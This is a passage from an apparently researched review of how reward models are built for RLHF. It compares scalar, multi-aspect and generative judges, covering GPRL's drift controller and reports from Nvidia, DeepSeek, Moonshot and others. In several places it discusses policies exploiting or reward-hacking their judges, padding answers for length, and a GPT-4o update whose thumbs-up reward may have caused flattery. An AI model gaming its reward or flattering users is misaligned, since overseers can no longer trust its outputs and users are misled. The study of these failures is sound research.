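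Suppose a padded answer is 2 standard deviations above average on the first aspect and 1 below on the other two. With equal weights, its total is $2-1-1=0$. A balanced answer that is 0.5 above average on all three gets 1.5 and wins. If the first aspect had raw scores ten times as large and the method added the raw scores, the padded answer would get $20-1-1=18$ and the balanced one $5+0.5+0.5=6$.

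The second part of GPRL watches for *drift*, a sign that the policy is exploiting one aspect. It calculates each aspect's share of the total variance among the responses and measures how far these shares have moved since the start of training:

$$D(t)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ is the share of aspect $l$ at step $t$. If the shares start equal and become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift is 0.46. When drift passes a threshold, a controller lowers the weight of the aspect whose share has grown, raises the other weights and increases the KL penalty. In this example, one medium-strength correction would multiply the three weights by about 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27. The weights and the penalty return to normal when the drift subsides.

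Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and with ordinary GRPO on a Bradley-Terry score. Both reward models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the model trained with GPRL won 56.5% of comparisons and the one trained on the scalar reward won 41.9%. The GPRL model also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 to 7.69) and WildBench (37.98 to 35.41), and its answers were shorter. The controller added 0.6 points after one epoch of training, 3.7 after three and 8.7 after five.

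The 14.6-point lead probably overstates the advantage, because the comparison uses the third epoch and the scalar run had peaked before then. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would see a smaller gap. All the training comparisons came from one dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

The ability to represent cycles also probably doesn't explain the result. A preference model with a single pair of numbers can represent them, and with that model GPRL scored 44.2%, only 2.3 points above the scalar reward. Umer and colleagues also tried the full preference model with two older algorithms, SPPO and GPO, which train on batches of compared responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates, with average answer lengths in brackets.

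| Algorithm | Bradley-Terry score | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6 (1,948) | 39.5 (2,385) |
| GPO | 40.4 (1,969) | 39.0 (3,249) |
| GRPO, or GPRL for the preference model | 41.9 (1,893) | 56.5 (1,600) |

With both older algorithms, the more expressive model did slightly worse and led to longer answers, so most of GPRL's gain must come from how it uses the separate aspects. Rescaling all three aspects together instead of individually lowered performance by about 4 points and made the answers long again.

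Umer and colleagues claim that any scalar reward must prefer a policy that exploits one aspect, but they prove this only for scalar rewards that already score that policy higher. A regression model with separate outputs for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity also provides several aspects, which a developer could rescale and monitor in the same way. The experiments had no such baseline, so they do not show whether GPRL needs a general preference model.

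## What developers report using

In the first technical reports on RLHF, the reward nearly always came from a scalar model. InstructGPT used a single reward model, trained on rankings. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and it was hard for a single model to do well on both. Meta used the two models to pick the best of several samples and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

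For Llama 3 (2024), Meta kept a scalar reward model but dropped reinforcement learning. The reward model typically scored 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the best response became a training example. Meta then used DPO to train the policy directly on comparisons. For Nemotron-4 340B (2024), Nvidia used a regression reward model that predicted the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Most of the alignment data were synthetic, and Nvidia dropped conversations that scored below a fixed threshold.

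DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) used simple rules to reward correct answers in mathematics and code. Its developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can exploit them during a long training run, and retraining them takes extra resources. They still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

### Rewards for each kind of task

Most reports since then similarly use program checks wherever an answer can be checked and a learned judge elsewhere, but they differ in the judge. For prompts without a reference answer, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) used a scalar model trained on human preferences. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used a language-model judge for general chat in Olmo 3 (2025). Nvidia adopted a generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and kept it in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, describes several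 generative judges in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explicitly abandons scalar reward models.

| Model | Developer, year | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | Rules, or a language model that compares the response with a reference answer | Scalar model |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, 2025 | Program checks | Language-model judge |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Nvidia, 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Generative model that compares two responses |
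| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Moonshot, 2026 | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, geometric measures for images | Generative models with several rubrics |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek, 2026 | Rules and test cases | The policy itself, as a generative model with rubrics |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Nvidia, 2026 | Tests for code, a language-model judge for mathematics and science, fixed formulas for video | Generative model, averaged over rubric scores |

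Checks can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit. Nvidia's newest programming tasks come from past olympiad-level competitions. A program compiles and runs each solution, and the reward is 1 if the solution gets full credit and 0 otherwise. When Kimi K2.5 has to outline an object in an image, the reward is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels would earn 80/120, or 0.67.

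Even tasks with checkable answers may need a learned judge. The specialist reasoning model behind Nemotron 3.5 Super trained mostly on science questions, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether its answers were correct.

However the judge works, the policy still gets one number per response in the end. Moonshot's reward for a model that splits a task among several helper agents is an example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), in a review of such systems, gives the formula as

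$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2r_{\text{finish}},$$

which adds bonuses for real speed gains and for helpers that finish their work to the reward for the task itself. Both $\lambda$s shrink to zero during training. Developers have mostly given up the scalar output layer, then, but not the scalar reward, and nothing in these reports suggests that they switched in order to represent preference cycles.

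### The reasons developers give

In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia says it chose a generative reward model because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, which reduces the risk that the policy exploits them. The report cites earlier research for this claim but doesn't test it. Results from matched experiments, such as the one in the DeepSeek-GRM paper, are less clear.

DeepSeek chose a generative reward model over a scalar one mainly to reduce human annotation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a scalar model needs extensive annotation, while a generative one needs only a small, varied set because it can reason through new cases. But scalar models can also learn from machine-made labels, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 models mostly did. A shortage of annotators is therefore a stronger reason to use language models as labelers than to have one write a judgment at every training step.

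The stronger argument may be that the judge changes along with the policy. In DeepSeek-V4 the same network writes responses and judges them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. A separate reward model stays fixed while the policy's responses drift away from the data the reward model was trained on. The risk of using one network is that both roles share the same errors, so if it has learned a false claim, it will probably approve that claim when judging. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring and better performance, but gives no figures for a scalar model in the same pipeline.

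Both DeepSeek and Moonshot give their judges rubrics. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, scoring each criterion separately and combining the results extends reinforcement learning to tasks without one right answer, but makes the reward depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

Moonshot argues that rules can't capture everything users care about. Its previous model, Kimi K2, judged its own open-ended answers against rubrics. K2.5 applies generative judges to coding, search and document writing as well as chat, and adds their verdicts to the program checks. Code that passes every test can therefore still lose reward for ignoring part of the request. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts to make exploitation harder. Like an ensemble, this presumably fails when the judge makes the same mistake under every rubric.

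### How Nvidia turns verdicts into rewards

Nvidia describes its judge in the most detail. It started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3, human votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety examples. The judge reads a conversation and two responses, and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then rates the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5 and gives a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own reward is

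$$R=-10F-|\hat h_1-h_1|-|\hat h_2-h_2|-|\hat k-k|,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the correct ratings, $k$ is the correct ranking, the hats mark the judge's predictions, and $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct values are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge gives 3, 2 and 3, its reward is −2.

This objective uses ratings and the strength of each preference, so a fair comparison would have to give the scalar model the same information.

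When the judge provides rewards for training a policy, each prompt has 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. To save computation, *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the responses in a circle and compares each only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in another, which reduces position bias, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings.

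If two responses get the same rating, the ranking $k$ breaks the tie by adding $3.5-k$ points to the first score and subtracting the same amount from the second. Tied responses can therefore end up further apart than responses with different ratings. If both get a 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3, while two responses rated 5 and 4 stay only 1 point apart. A self-consistent judge will rarely combine equal ratings with a strong ranking, so the problem may be small in practice.

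Circular comparison also makes a response's reward depend partly on which neighbour it is compared with. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another Nvidia report, uses the same type of judge but compares every pair of responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* instead compares every response with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model. It also replaces the overall rating with an average of rubric scores. Nvidia doesn't report how much either change improved the policy.

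The judge uses about 22 billion parameters for each token it writes, and Nemotron 3 Nano uses about 3 billion, so a token of judgment takes around seven times as much computation as a token of the response. For Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia trained a new judge with a penalty for long reasoning. Nvidia reports that this and a technique for predicting several tokens at once made training substantially faster.

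### Ablations of length, not of the judge

During Nvidia's RLHF, responses quickly grew longer even though the judge saw only the final answers. Most of the growth came from the policy reasoning for longer on prompts that didn't need it. Nvidia distinguishes this from exploitation of the judge.

The remedy compares each response with others to the same prompt. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. Nvidia subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the reward. With three responses whose reasoning takes 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments are +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. Nvidia adjusts for the length of final answers in the same way, and the shortest response gets a further 0.5 if its quality is in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no reported loss of accuracy.

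Moonshot's Toggle method alternates between two phases. In the first, correct answers to problems the model already solves often enough earn their reward only if they fit a token budget. The second phase has no such budget. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output length by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

No report in the table gives a comparable figure for replacing a scalar model with a generative one while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. The closest test of a scalar reward is in an older Ai2 report on Tülu 3 (2024). Ai2 tried adding a reward model's scores to its program checks for mathematics and instruction following, and found that the checks worked better alone. This supports not using learned scores on tasks that have a reliable check, but it doesn't show which learned judge is best for the remaining tasks.

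### Supporting roles for scalar models

A scalar reward model can be useful even when it doesn't supply the main reward. In 2024, reward models were used to rank samples for Llama 3 and to filter data for Nemotron-4. For Tülu 3, Ai2 used a reward model as the starting point for the critic in reinforcement learning.

Scalar models can also check generative judges, as the meta reward model does in the DeepSeek-GRM research. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't mention such a check when it describes its judge.

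Language models are also taking over some of the filtering. In preparing the training data for Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia kept free-form answers about videos only if a language model judged them equivalent to the reference answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.90. For questions about company filings, it checked the answers with repeated votes and a model that selects the best candidate.

### Why adoption is weak evidence of quality

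The reports show that generative rewards are practical in large training runs, which their cost had made doubtful before 2025. It is much harder to tell whether they produce better policies, because developers change many things at once. Pan and colleagues point out that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, data selection and labelling, and how responses are sampled.

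On Arena-Hard v2, a test of chat ability, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 scored 57.8. The models differed in pretraining, data and length controls, so the gap may not come from Nvidia's generative judge. Nemotron's lead comes entirely from the hard prompts, where it scored 72.1 against Qwen's 49.6. On creative writing, where a reward has to depend most on taste, Nemotron scored lower, 63.2 against 66.0.

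In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the same model family, Nvidia reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages, as it had before. Nvidia also uses a generative judge in this family, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement comes from the judge.

The released model may also be trained on the reward only indirectly. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models by reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to reproduce their token probabilities on responses that the single model generates. Nemotron 3.5 Super goes through a similar stage. A flaw in one judge might therefore affect a specialist more than the released model, or the released model might reproduce the flaw's effects in full.

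*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an ordinary training procedure and attributes "essentially all" of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable data and environments. The type of reward has little to do with this explanation. Automated agents turn real software projects into tasks with tests, so these tasks no longer need a learned judge of either kind. Other agents attempt the tasks, and a further agent looks for errors and ways to cheat.

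There are also fewer independent decisions than reports. Nvidia reused one recipe, with changes, in several models, and built its first judge on a Qwen model. Developers read each other's papers and keep what already works in their code, so a method can spread without anyone rerunning the comparison that would justify it.

### Developers that don't disclose their reward models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish accounts of this kind for their flagship models. OpenAI withheld training details from its GPT-4 report (2023), though the report mentions that GPT-4 itself graded some responses for safety. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-4o update had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the model's excessive flattery. Google's Gemini 2.5 report (2025) mentions verifiable and generative rewards without describing their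 design. Anthropic's reports refer to human and AI feedback but don't specify the reward model. Even open developers may publish the details after the model, as Moonshot did with K3 (Kimi, 2026).

The apparent move away from scalar models therefore comes from companies and institutes that release their weights. They may have less human preference data than a company with hundreds of millions of users, so they may have more reason to prefer a judge that needs few labels. A company with many new human comparisons could still reasonably train a scalar model on them.
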